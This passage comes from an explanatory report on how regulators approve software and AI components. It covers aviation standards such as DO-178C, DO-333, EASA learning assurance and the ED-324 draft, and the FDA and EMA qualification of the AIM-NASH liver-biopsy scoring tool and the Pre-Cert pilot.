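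The engineers had considered this kind of error. They had found seven variables whose conversion might fail, but protected only four to limit the load on the computer. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. Several of the project's partners agreed to this decision, but the inquiry found no justification for it in the source code, and outside reviewers were unlikely to find one among so many documents.

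Nobody rechecked that reasoning for Ariane 5. The partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so the supplier never tested against it. A ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault. The full flight simulations could have too, but the engineers ran them with software models instead of the real units, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified.

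### What a written assumption would have caught

Lions concluded that a declared limitation would have revealed the mismatch, and that such declarations should be mandatory for critical equipment. That seems right, if incomplete. If the supplier had written that the horizontal value must stay below 32,767 for the first 40 seconds of flight, an Ariane 5 engineer could have checked this against the planned trajectory. Even a vaguer note that the analysis covered only Ariane 4 trajectories would probably have led somebody to ask about Ariane 5.

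Developers can only write down an assumption they have noticed. Lions also found that when the designers left the variable unprotected, nobody had fully analysed what values it might take after lift-off. A supplier who thinks a value can't physically exceed the limit has little reason to list the limit as a condition of use. Aviation Today gives a similar example of a graphics library for cockpit displays, written for aircraft that never bank beyond 90 degrees. Its developers might not recognise that as an assumption until someone wants to use the library in an aircraft that banks further.

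A written assumption also helps only if the integrator has something to compare it with. The unit's requirements omitted Ariane 5's trajectory, so a reviewer who worked only from those documents could have read the warning without knowing that it applied.

The note also wouldn't have changed the decision to shut down the processor or to run the same software in the backup. Other parts of the FAA's procedure might have helped. An integrator following it would have had to ask why the alignment function was running in a rocket that didn't need it, and to test how the unit responded to out-of-range values. Integration tests under realistic flight conditions are especially valuable because they can expose assumptions nobody has thought of. Lions recommended that the project identify the implicit assumptions in its flight software and run complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible.

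### A foundation model as a reusable component

Many products can share a foundation model, as they can an operating system, but its developer would struggle to supply the data the FAA requires for an accepted component. Those data include a description of the component's interface, with the inputs it needs, their characteristics, and its timing and memory requirements. A language model's interface is easy to describe in these terms, since it takes in text up to a certain length and produces more text. But that description gives the integrator almost no information about which texts the model handles correctly. The limit in Ariane's software was a single number that anyone could have written down. Nobody can specify a similar limit for the maintenance questions a model will answer correctly, so it is hard to say what an out-of-range input would be.

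The data sheet also has to list the component's functions. A model's developers can list the tasks they have tested, but the model will attempt many others, and users often find abilities the developers never tested for. The mechanic's assistant only needs to answer questions from the maintenance manuals, but the model behind it can also write poetry, translate contracts and produce plausible torque settings that aren't in any manual. An integrator can't identify all these unused functions, let alone show that nothing will activate them.

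A frozen version is easier to supply because a company can keep its own copy of the model, as with AI tools, but the evidence would apply only to that copy. LynxOS-178 had three accepted versions in fourteen years, whereas developers of foundation models often release a new model within months.

Integrators can add some of the missing limits themselves. For example, they could restrict the mechanic's assistant to displaying passages copied word for word from the manual. The software that enforces this rule is ordinary code with a short list of functions, and its developer could seek credit for it. The model might still choose the wrong passage, so the integrator would have to test for that in its own product.

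## Standards that accept a class of techniques, from formal proof to machine learning

A standard for a technique can help many more companies than an accepted component, which saves work only for those that want that component. Any company can follow the standard with its own tools and code. Such a standard is the closest regulators come in practice to approving a technique. Aviation has three in regular use, and a joint American and European committee has been working on a fourth, for machine learning, since 2019.

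### Three supplements to DO-178C

The three existing standards came out with DO-178C in December 2011, as supplements to it. Each adjusts DO-178C's objectives for companies that work in a certain way:

- DO-331 is for model-based development, in which engineers describe the software in diagrams that a computer can run. The company has to declare whether each model states requirements or describes a design, because engineers can't check a design against itself. Some simulation of the model counts as verification, as long as engineers also check which parts of the model the simulation exercised.
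- DO-332 is for object-oriented code, where one instruction can run different pieces of code. "Read the sensor" might run one routine for a radar altimeter and another for a satellite receiver. The company has to show that every routine can safely stand in for the general one, for instance by putting each of them through the general one's tests.
- DO-333 is for formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that software has a certain property.

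Companies could use formal methods before 2011, but DO-178B treated them as an alternative method, so each company had to justify its use of them to the authority. Airbus did so for some of the A380's software, replacing unit tests (tests of one small piece of code at a time) with proofs. DO-333 established that proofs can count as certification evidence in general, so a company now has to justify only how it uses them.

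### What a company has to justify before a proof replaces a test

Suppose a function takes two 16-bit numbers and must never command more than 20 degrees of rudder. The inputs have about 4.3 billion possible combinations. Engineers might test fifty of them, but a formal proof would show that the function stays within the limit for every combination.

DO-333 describes three families of formal analysis. Deductive proof derives a property of the system step by step, model checking explores every state the system can reach, and abstract interpretation calculates a safe overestimate of the values each variable can take. The company has to justify whichever method it picks.

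Above all, it has to show that the method is sound, meaning it never reports that a property holds when it doesn't. A tool that follows a loop for ten passes and then stops isn't sound if the loop can run eleven times. A sound method may still raise false alarms, but those only waste engineers' time. The notation also needs an exact mathematical meaning, and somebody has to check that the formulas match the written requirements.

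The company must also list and justify the assumptions behind the proof. For example, a correct proof that the velocity conversion never overflowed on Ariane 4 would not have applied to Ariane 5.

The mathematics also has to match the program that runs on the aircraft. A proof may assume exact numbers, but computers round them, and on many computers adding 0.1 ten times gives a result slightly different from 1. A proof about source code doesn't automatically hold for the compiled program, since the compiler may have introduced an error. The company has to analyse the compiled program, show that the compiler preserved the property, or keep the tests.

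Formal proofs can replace many reviews and much of the testing of code against its requirements. But engineers also use those tests to measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercise. Code that no test reaches may not implement any requirement. A company that drops the tests has to find such code another way and show that its requirements are complete. It also has to run some tests on the aircraft's own computer, because no proof can show that the hardware meets the proof's assumptions.

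### Why machine learning did not fit

Formal methods change how engineers check software, but people still write the requirements and the code. In machine learning, engineers collect examples, such as photographs of runways with the corners marked. A training program then adjusts a model's weights, which may number in the millions, until the model's outputs match the examples.

The joint committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, began by listing how machine learning conflicts with existing practice. SAE International published the list as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, discusses the same problems from the point of view of three manufacturers, Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace.

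One problem is traceability. In conventional software, an engineer can point to the lines of code that carry out the requirement "warn the crew below 500 feet", but nobody can point to the weights that let a neural network recognise a wet runway. Even the requirement is only partly written down. No document could define what a runway looks like in every possible image, so example images have to define it.

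Structural coverage fails for a different reason. If the tests of an ordinary program never go below 500 feet, the code for the low-altitude warning never runs, and engineers can see the gap. A neural network performs much the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a single test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. A network trained without any images of snow would get the same score. The company would therefore meet the coverage objective while learning almost nothing about whether the network works.

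### Learning assurance for a visual landing system

EASA's response is learning assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process so that the trained model meets its requirements and generalises, meaning it performs well on inputs it never saw in training. EASA developed the idea in a series of non-binding concept papers, from which companies can learn what the agency is likely to ask for. In its March 2024 paper, EASA partially applies the guidance to several use cases, including a visual landing guidance system that it studied with the company Daedalean.

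Suppose a company is building a system of this kind, which finds the runway in camera images and marks its corners. The company first defines the operational design domain, the conditions in which the model has to work. To use invented figures, these might be daylight, visibility above 5 kilometres, paved runways and approach angles between 2.5 and 4 degrees. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest concept paper, explains that the agency treats these limits as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can't trace an output back to a rule, but they can check whether the aircraft was within the declared limits at the time.

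The domain determines what data the company needs. If it includes five kinds of light, four kinds of weather and six runway surfaces, there are 120 combinations, and the company has to show that its images represent them adequately. The company also sets quality requirements, such as how many pixels a marked corner may be from its true position, and checks the images against them. It then divides the images into a training set, a validation set for tuning the model and a test set for the final evaluation.

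Next, engineers design and train the model, keeping records that let an auditor trace the finished version back to its data and training run. They don't have to qualify the training software unless they want certification credit for it. EASA would rather they relied on the software as little as possible and checked the trained model, much as a company can leave a code generator unqualified if it verifies the generated code.

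The company then verifies the trained model on images it hasn't used before, including blurred and noisy ones. EASA also asks for a quantified bound on how well the model generalises. The simplest calculation is for a test with no failures. If the model has a probability *p* of missing the runway in any one image, the chance that it passes *n* independent images is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 99 per cent confident that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, the company needs about 4,600 images, enough to bring that chance below 0.01 when *p* is 0.001.

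A camera recording 30 frames a second collects 4,600 images in under three minutes. But frames from a single approach are nearly identical, so they don't count as independent. The images also have to resemble those from the approaches aircraft will fly, and the formula can't establish that they do.

Implementation comes next. Engineers usually train the model on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a much smaller onboard computer, perhaps by rounding its weights to fewer digits. They have to document each conversion and show that it doesn't degrade the model. The ordinary standards for airborne software and hardware apply to the converted model.

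Finally, the company tests the model on the onboard computer with the rest of the system. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that checking the software in isolation isn't enough to confirm that the installed model matches the trained one. If the company later changes the onboard computer, it has to work out which objectives it must meet again.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down one side and testing up the other. Learning assurance adds another V for data and training, which is why EASA calls the process W-shaped.

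The company also has to make the outputs understandable. Engineers and accident investigators need enough technical detail and recorded data to work out why the model failed. A pilot on final approach needs something much simpler, such as a clear warning that the system can no longer detect the runway.

### Why EASA starts with less critical systems

EASA won't initially accept machine learning at software levels A or B. It also limits applicants to supervised learning, in which the model learns from examples with correct answers, and requires training to be finished before the model goes into service. Applicants can't get lighter treatment by arguing that the model is only a small part of a larger system.

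One reason for this caution may be that testing alone can't practically show that a neural network is safe enough. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of airliner systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that rate with 99 per cent confidence, a company would need about 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure. Conventional software can't pass such a test either, but engineers trust it at level A because they can also inspect the design and trace every line of code to a requirement. They mostly can't do this with a neural network.

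### From supervised learning to symbolic AI

EASA has widened its guidance in stages. Its first concept paper, in December 2021, covered only machine learning that assists people, which EASA calls Level 1 AI. The 2024 paper added Level 2, in which people and AI systems work as a team. These levels describe how much control people keep and are separate from software levels A to E. By then EASA already counted large language models as AI, but its guidance still applied only to machine learning, including deep learning.

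In June 2026 EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of facts and rules. It also covers Level 3 (advanced automation), where the person responsible may be elsewhere or not involved.

A new technique needs its own version of the data step. A reinforcement learning system has no labeled photographs to check, so engineers have to check whether its training scenarios were complete and realistic. For symbolic AI, they check the knowledge base in the same way. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the paper also offers a way to approve off-the-shelf models, such as large language models, with strict limits on how critical their function may be. The post describes a separate proposal to lower a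 system's required assurance level by one if the company shows that the AI makes operations safer overall. The reduction wouldn't be available for the most catastrophic failures.

Binding rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025 EASA took the first step in turning its guidance into regulation by publishing Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to EASA's summary, the proposal contains detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and Level 2 systems. A second proposal was due in 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

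The comment period closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had yet to respond to the comments and that the second proposal was still to come. That proposal is supposed to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation, such as aircraft design or airports. Without it, a manufacturer can see what kind of evidence EASA has in mind but not exactly how that evidence will fit into an application to certify an aircraft. Meanwhile, EASA handles individual projects through special conditions and a document called a Certification Review Item, both based on the concept papers.

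### How the FAA accepted one neural network

The FAA, by contrast, prefers to learn from particular applications and write general guidance afterwards. Its 2024 roadmap tells companies to use existing certification processes unless these clearly don't work, and to start with less critical functions. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The first approvals will be for learned AI only.

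Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins Aerospace, describe how this went for a Collins function that recommends the best cruising altitude to the pilot. The company wanted to replace a slow conventional calculation with a compact neural network. It chose this function, which is level D, because a bad recommendation does little harm when the pilot makes the decision.

Collins gave the FAA a white paper describing the network's design, intended operating conditions, training data, training procedure, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing regulations and recorded the agreement in an issue paper, the FAA's usual way of resolving novel questions in a certification project. The network had to meet the normal level of assurance even though it was a small part of a larger system.

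The case shows that a neural network can get through the existing process, at least at level D. It is much weaker evidence that a network for a function like visual landing could do the same. The cruise network replaced a calculation, so Collins could presumably generate as many correct answers as it wanted to compare with the network's output. A visual landing network can't be checked this way, because nobody has a formula that turns camera images into the positions of runway corners.

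EASA's approach is closer to approving a technique in advance, while the FAA's is closer to certifying each system. However, the Collins issue paper applies to equipment approvals under several of the FAA's technical standards, so the agreement has some use beyond a single product.

### ED-324, the common standard still in draft

Manufacturers would like both authorities to accept the same evidence, as they do for conventional software under DO-178C. The joint committee is writing a standard for that purpose, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment.

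The draft follows the same W-shaped process as EASA's guidance. Its basic unit is the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models plus the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. The ordinary standards still apply to the rest of the system. In the landing system, the constituent would include the network and the code that resizes the camera images, while the cockpit display would stay under DO-178C alone.

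According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the first edition will cover only supervised models that don't adapt in service, and companies can't use it for functions above level C. It also leaves out information security and human factors. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the committee couldn't agree on initial guidance for levels A and B.

Progress has been slow. SAE's first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

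After the standard is published, the FAA and EASA must each accept it as a way of meeting their regulations before it has any legal effect. Both have reservations. EASA worried that the standard would arrive too late to support the agency's rulemaking, which looks like a fair concern now that the date has slipped by half a year.

The FAA's objection is about substance. It thinks the draft puts too much weight on how a company develops a model and too little on evaluating the model that ends up in the aircraft. It wants each applicant to set requirements for six characteristics of the model and show that the deployed system meets them:

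- precision, or how closely its outputs agree with the expected ones
- behaviour, both inside and outside its intended operating conditions
- expected error when it makes predictions in use
- a statistical level of confidence in its outputs
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- completeness of the data across the range of valid inputs

A company could fully follow the development process and still produce a landing system that fails to detect the runway whenever the sun is low. The FAA's list is more likely to reveal this flaw. But good test results can also mislead if the test images have the same gaps as the training images, and a careful check of how the company collected its data might reveal those gaps. The two approaches seem complementary, though a manufacturer that has to satisfy both authorities separately will pay for much of the work twice.

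### What the standard settles and what each company still has to show

| | Formal proof under DO-333 | Machine learning under the ED-324 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques covered | Any formal analysis that the company can show to be sound | Supervised models that stay fixed after training |
| Software levels | A to D | C and D |
| Kinds of evidence | Proofs, with justified methods and assumptions | Records of data and training, and test results for the trained and the installed model |
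| Work left to the company | Turn requirements into formulas, show that the proof fits the code, test on the target computer | Define the operating conditions, collect the data, set performance targets, test the whole system |
| Judgement left to the authority | Whether the justification is convincing | Whether the evidence is sufficient for this function |

Neither document approves a product. Two companies can both follow ED-324 and build landing systems of very different quality, because they set different targets and photograph different runways. But under the standard, they would not have to argue with the authority over whether this kind of evidence can count at all.

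They would still have to argue about how much evidence is enough. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) list many kinds of relevant evidence, from data quality to tests of the converted model, in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report meant to help the FAA write its guidance. They deliberately leave open how much evidence would be sufficient for a function of a given criticality. For example, a standard can require images of wet runways without settling whether a company needs 500 of them or 50,000.

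EASA has tried to narrow this gap with MLEAP, a two-year research project carried out by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, EASA's announcement of the final report, the project aimed to identify concrete ways of complying with learning assurance. It looked at how to measure generalisation, robustness and the completeness of data. Much still depends on what the company and the authority agree on for each project.

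### Do technique standards arrive too late?

The committee began work in 2019 and, if it keeps to its current date, will have taken about seven years to produce a standard for supervised learning at the two lower software levels. Developers haven't waited for the standard. Ryan reports that EASA received 50 entries for a competition in September 2026, and that the ten finalists included a cockpit system to help crews compare options during a flight. The first edition of ED-324 won't give companies what they need to use a language model or reinforcement learning in an aircraft.

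One reply is that a standard stays useful longer if it states objectives and doesn't prescribe a technique. DO-178C doesn't prescribe a programming language, and DO-333 doesn't name an approved proof tool, so a company can use a prover invented last year. EASA hopes its NPA will similarly lay "a flexible and solid foundation for future adaptation as technology evolves", according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*. The objective that a model should work throughout its declared operating conditions applies equally well to new and old kinds of network.

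This reply is partly right, but DO-178C was already neutral between techniques and still didn't fit neural networks. Its coverage objective relied on software having branches that a test can miss. People had little reason to notice this while they wrote all the code. The objective's underlying aim, to find behaviour that nobody asked for, still applies much better than the method of measuring it.

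Learning assurance probably contains similar assumptions. For example, it requires a company to check its training data, which is possible only if the company has the data. A manufacturer that photographs its own runways does, but one that buys a foundation model from someone else usually doesn't.

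## Qualifying a medical tool for one stated use, and the attempt to approve developers

Under DO-330, a company has to claim credit for a software tool separately for each aircraft system. Medical regulators can instead qualify a tool once for a stated context of use, and any company may then rely on it within that context. The FDA qualified its first AI tool for drug trials this way in December 2025. From 2017 to 2022, the agency also experimented with a much broader approach, approving companies that make medical software, but this never became a permanent programme.

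### Three steps to qualification

A drug development tool is something that helps companies test drugs, such as a blood marker that warns of organ damage. The FDA qualifies these tools under section 507 of the main US law on food and drugs. The tool's developer, which doesn't have to be a drug company, goes through three steps:

1. It sends a letter of intent, which explains why drug developers need the tool and proposes a context of use. The FDA's instructions also ask for a summary that the agency can publish.
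2. It submits a qualification plan, which sets out how it will gather the evidence for that context of use.
3. It submits a full qualification package with the data and analyses, and the FDA makes its decision.

Once the FDA qualifies a tool, drug companies that stay within its context of use don't have to resubmit the evidence for it, and the FDA doesn't review that evidence again, according to PathAI (2025), the developer of the first qualified AI tool. This is a form of certification credit. The drug company still has to show that its drug is safe and effective.

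The last step alone took almost two years for one safety marker, an enzyme called glutamate dehydrogenase. The FDA received the full package in December 2023 and sent its *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* in 2025.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has a similar procedure, which ends in a qualification opinion. If the opinion is favourable, EMA's medicines committee can accept evidence from the tool as scientifically valid in later applications.

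### A program that scores liver biopsies

The first AI tool to get through either procedure was AIM-NASH, which PathAI, a company in Boston, built for trials of drugs against MASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. (NASH is the disease's old name, and PathAI now calls the tool AIM-MASH.) To find out whether a drug works, pathologists examine small samples of liver from before and after treatment and score four features: fat, inflammation, ballooning (swelling of liver cells) and fibrosis (scarring). Fibrosis runs from stage 0 (none) to stage 4 (cirrhosis). Pathologists often disagree about these scores, so trials commonly rely on a panel of three.

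AIM-NASH works from scanned slides. One group of neural networks labels every pixel, for example as fat or scar tissue, and a second group turns the resulting map into the four scores. PathAI trained the second group on scores from ten pathologists. During training, these networks also estimated how much too high or too low each pathologist tended to score, and the finished program leaves those biases out.

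### The exact context of use

EMA's committee adopted the final *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) on 27 February 2025. EMA's draft of the opinion (2024) sets out the agreed context of use, which has four main limits:

- Trials: phase 2 and phase 3 trials of treatments for MASH.
- Purpose: deciding which patients can enter a trial and, where the results depend on biopsies, scoring those results.
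- User: a single central pathologist, who checks that the sample is usable, looks for anything else of note, and then accepts or rejects each of the four scores.
- Equipment: slides scanned on one model of scanner, the Aperio AT2.

PathAI had started with a larger claim. The title of its *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)* to the FDA described the model's scores as a "surrogate endpoint", a measurement that stands in for how patients eventually fare. The tool was qualified only as an aid to a pathologist. EMA was still tightening the wording in January 2024, when it told PathAI to define more clearly who the pathologist was and how the tool fitted into a trial.

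On 8 December 2025, the FDA also qualified the tool as an aid in MASH trials. The FDA (2025) stresses that pathologists "are fully responsible for final interpretation" and look at the slide itself as well as the program's scores. Neither decision allows a hospital to use AIM-NASH to diagnose patients.

### How PathAI tested it

PathAI needed reference scores to compare the program with. Two expert pathologists scored each sample, and a third settled any disagreement. PathAI then measured how closely other readings matched the reference, using a statistic called weighted kappa:

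κ = 1 − (average difference between the two sets of scores) ÷ (average difference expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the fibrosis results from PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response*, a set of answers to EMA, readings by pathologists using the program differed from the reference by 0.37 of a stage on average. If the same readings had been paired with the reference scores at random, the average difference would have been about 1.07 stages. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.37/1.07, or about 0.65.

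The first of two main studies tested the program alone on 607 samples from three trials. The second tested the whole procedure, including the pathologist, on 1,501 samples, also from three trials. Six pathologists worked with the program and eight others without it, and at least three of the eight read each sample. The table shows the agreement with the reference scores.

| Feature | First study: program alone | First study: pathologists alone | Second study: pathologist with program | Second study: pathologists alone |
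|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.679 | 0.724 | 0.677 | 0.674 |
| Inflammation | 0.412 | 0.402 | 0.419 | 0.297 |
| Ballooning | 0.597 | 0.430 | 0.563 | 0.414 |
| Fibrosis | 0.654 | 0.630 | 0.653 | 0.645 |

PathAI had to show that the program's kappa was at most 0.1 below that of the unaided pathologists, even at the pessimistic end of the margin of error. The program met this test for all four features in both studies, and it was clearly better than the pathologists on ballooning both times.

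The advantage on inflammation is less convincing. The program's agreement with the reference barely changed between the two studies, while the unaided pathologists' agreement fell from 0.402 to 0.297. The program looks better in the second study mainly because the pathologists did worse. EMA asked about this, and PathAI replied that the second set of samples was larger and more varied, which EMA accepted as an explanation.

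AIM-NASH has a more obvious advantage in consistency. It gives the same image the same score every time, which a tired pathologist may not. PathAI also rescanned about 140 samples on three days, and with three operators on three scanners, to see whether small differences between scans changed the scores. PathAI had set a benchmark of 85 per cent agreement, based on published results for pathologists. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Quality Assurance*, a review of AI in medicine, the program beat that benchmark.

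EMA pointed out that the main comparison wasn't quite right, because one pathologist with AIM-NASH would replace a panel of three in a trial, and so the program should be compared with a panel. PathAI made that comparison in an extra, exploratory analysis. The assisted readings scored slightly below the panel of unaided pathologists but within the margin of 0.1. PathAI's current advertising claim that the tool is "as accurate as a consensus of pathologists" rests on this analysis. In its announcement, the FDA said only that assisted readings matched the expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists' readings did.

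### Where the evidence is weaker

The program performs poorly on early scarring. The experts placed 170 samples in the second study at fibrosis stage 1. Pathologists using the program agreed with the experts on 59 of them, or 35 per cent, while unaided pathologists agreed on 60 per cent. Those using the program placed 77 of the samples at stage 2 or 3. Many MASH trials admit only patients at those two stages, so the error could let in people whose disease is too mild.

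Few samples came from people with little or no disease. Only 12 of the samples with usable fibrosis readings were at stage 0, because the trials that supplied them mostly enrolled sicker patients. PathAI generated all the validation data in the United States, and EMA recommended that the company include pathologists from other regions if it repeats the work.

The pathologist can't correct all of these errors. In the procedure that PathAI proposed and EMA found acceptable, a pathologist may reject a score only if it is off by two points or more. The sample then goes to a second pathologist. The rule is meant to stop pathologists from reintroducing their own biases, and without it the program would do little for consistency. But of the 497 fibrosis readings that differed from the reference, 465 were off by exactly one stage, which is below the threshold for rejection. One stage can decide whether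 a patient enters the trial, and PathAI's analysis counted any drop of a stage or more as a response to treatment.

PathAI therefore compared biopsies from before and after treatment in 353 patients to see whether the program changed how many seemed to respond. EMA saw no important difference, but it left open whether the problem with early stages was systematic. It advised drug companies to check whether a drug's apparent effect depends on whether the program or people scored the slides.

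One supporting study tested the coloured overlays that AIM-NASH can display to show where it found each feature. Three pathologists judged whether the overlays were correct. The overlays for ballooning missed too many swollen cells to meet PathAI's target, largely because one pathologist counted cells that the other two did not. EMA noted that the study had formally not succeeded but accepted the result, partly because a pathologist also reads the slide. That reasoning is slightly circular, since the overlays are there to help the pathologist check the program.

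### A locked model and five years of paperwork

EMA qualified AIM-NASH in a "locked" state, so PathAI would lose the qualification if it retrained or replaced the model. EMA encourages improvements but warns that major changes might require a new qualification. Because EMA has no procedure for amending an existing qualification, the drug company has to report and justify any change, however small, in the marketing application for each drug whose trials used the tool. This would become impractical if PathAI changed the tool often.

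PathAI sent its letter of intent to the FDA on 30 April 2020, so the process took five years and seven months. It first submitted a qualification plan in December 2020 and had revised it four times by March 2023. EMA received a first draft of PathAI's documents in October 2020 and adopted its opinion four years and four months later. That time includes PathAI's work running the studies as well as the regulators' reviews.

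Meanwhile, doctors renamed the disease MASH. In August 2025, the FDA accepted a letter of intent for a scan that measures liver stiffness and might replace the biopsy (FDA, 2025). If the agency eventually qualifies the scan as an endpoint for MASH trials, companies may need fewer biopsies and have less use for a program that scores them.

### Predicting liver injury, and tools for device makers

The FDA has a separate programme, ISTAND, for tools that don't fit its established categories, such as biomarkers. Under this programme, it has accepted a letter of intent for an AI model that predicts whether a new drug will damage the liver. The model compares the drug's chemical structure with those of older drugs whose risk is known. The FDA says companies would use the model for small-molecule drugs before the first trials in people, alongside other evidence.

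Accepting the letter is the first of the three steps, so nobody can rely on the model yet. It may also be harder to validate than AIM-NASH. Experts can read the same slides as AIM-NASH and compare their findings with its output, but a prediction about a new drug can be checked only against what later happens to patients, and many drugs never reach patients. The FDA says current models don't accurately identify the risk in humans.

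A parallel programme covers medical device development tools, which device makers use to test their products, and also qualifies each tool for a context of use. The omission-checker for radiology reports might go through this programme if it helped several companies test their devices.

### Approving the company first

In July 2017 the FDA launched the Software Precertification pilot, usually called Pre-Cert, for companies that make medical software. These companies may update a product many times a year, and the FDA thought that its rules, which date from 1976, suited them badly. It wanted to find out whether it could examine the company first and then spend less time on each product. Lenz (2022), in *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, describes four parts:

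- In the excellence appraisal, the FDA examined how the company designs, tests and maintains its software.
- In the review determination, it would decide whether a particular product needed a review before sale.
- The streamlined review would be a shorter version of the usual one, for products that still needed it.
- In real-world monitoring, the company would keep collecting data on how its products performed.

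If the company behind the radiology tool had taken part, FDA staff would have talked to its engineers, security specialists and customer service team. They would have looked at how many complaints the company received and how often it had to withdraw a faulty release. If the company had done well, its next product might have needed only a short review, or none.

Nine companies took part. The FDA collected 250 indicators and measures from their practices and other sources, and sorted them into nine categories such as complaints, defects and security. It then tested the idea on applications it had already reviewed, replacing some of the usual software documents with an appraisal summary. It also planned to prepare mock applications in the Pre-Cert style alongside real ones and compare the two decisions. The mock applications had no effect on whether a real device reached the market.

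### What the FDA learned

The agency published its conclusions, some of them encouraging, in *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022). Information about how a company develops software can apply to several of its devices, so the FDA might not need to ask for it every time. Data on how a company's processes perform also proved more informative than its written procedures alone.

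But the FDA found that an appraisal could not replace device-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Even for low-risk devices, the agency wasn't ready to say which ones could go on sale based on the appraisal alone. The radiology tool's developer, for example, could have excellent test procedures and few complaints, and its new model might still drop the word "no" from a report.

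The appraisal summaries were also awkward to use. FDA reviewers could work with a bare statement that the company had passed, if they didn't have to look further, or with a full report they could study in depth, but a short summary raised more questions than it answered. Lenz remarks that the full report might take as much work to write as the documents it was meant to replace.

### Why Pre-Cert stopped

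Legal limits caused much of the pilot's trouble. A US agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it asks the same questions of ten or more people or companies, so the pilot stopped at nine participants. The FDA also couldn't require them to provide information that existing law didn't already require. They volunteered a good deal, but in different forms, and the agency found it hard to develop a consistent method from it.

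The pilot could formally use only De Novo, the FDA's route to market for new kinds of device with no equivalent on sale. Few of the nine companies' products qualified. When the FDA authorises a device this way, it also sets conditions for later devices of the same kind. Conditions written for a company in the pilot would therefore have applied to competitors that the FDA had never appraised.

The FDA caused some of the problems itself. It deliberately began the appraisals without fixed criteria to avoid settling the design too early. As a result, the appraisals were too vague to support decisions about real products. The agency concluded that Pre-Cert was "not practical to implement" under current law and that Congress would have to change the law first, but it didn't say in detail what the new law should contain.

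The idea had been popular with industry. Al-Faruque (2022), in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, interviewed Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who had warned the agency for years that it lacked the authority for such a program. Thompson thought the FDA had wasted time and money on a plan it should have known wouldn't work, and he blamed companies for encouraging it. He still wanted some new route for software, but in the meantime he preferred change plans agreed in advance, which he thought the FDA could largely allow under existing law.

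Approving companies could also favour established manufacturers, which have years of data on complaints and defects to show the FDA. A start-up with a better product may have none. AIM-NASH's evaluation didn't depend on this kind of data.

### Why the narrow approval got further

The regulators could ask whether a pathologist using AIM-NASH scores the samples about as well as other pathologists do, and PathAI could run a study to measure this and pass or fail. They could still argue about the margin or the choice of samples. The FDA had no similar test for a company. It started from the plausible premise that good development processes lead to safe devices, but the pilot included too few devices to show how far a good appraisal predicts a good product.

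These two cases don't rule out approving developers. Section 507 gave the FDA a legal basis for qualifying tools, but Pre-Cert had nothing comparable. With a suitable law, fixed criteria and more companies, an appraisal of the developer might well replace part of each review. The FDA suggested a version in which its staff would focus on clinical performance, cybersecurity and anything else they can't learn from studying the company. That would save less review work than the original plan, but it seems realistic.

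Narrow approval is also slow. PathAI spent more than five years on one disease, one kind of trial and one scanner. A language model that people use for hundreds of tasks would need a separate context of use for many of them, and developers would replace the model long before regulators had reviewed them all.

Even AIM-NASH's qualification involves some trust in the developer. PathAI uses its own change procedure to decide whether a change to the program is major or minor, and only major changes trigger a new validation. When EMA reviewed three updates, PathAI had already classed them as low-risk, based partly on tests on a limited number of slides. EMA agreed with the classifications, but a regulator that accepts such a procedure has to form some view of the company that runs it.

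## Reviewing each medical device for its intended use

The FDA ordinarily reviews medical software one product at a time, a procedure that Pre-Cert never replaced. The review starts from the intended use. Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. That includes a program that finds fractures in X-rays but not one that schedules X-ray appointments. According to the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for an advisory committee, evidence of the maker's intent can include the product's design and the way a company distributes it, as well as the maker's own description.

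### Three routes to the market

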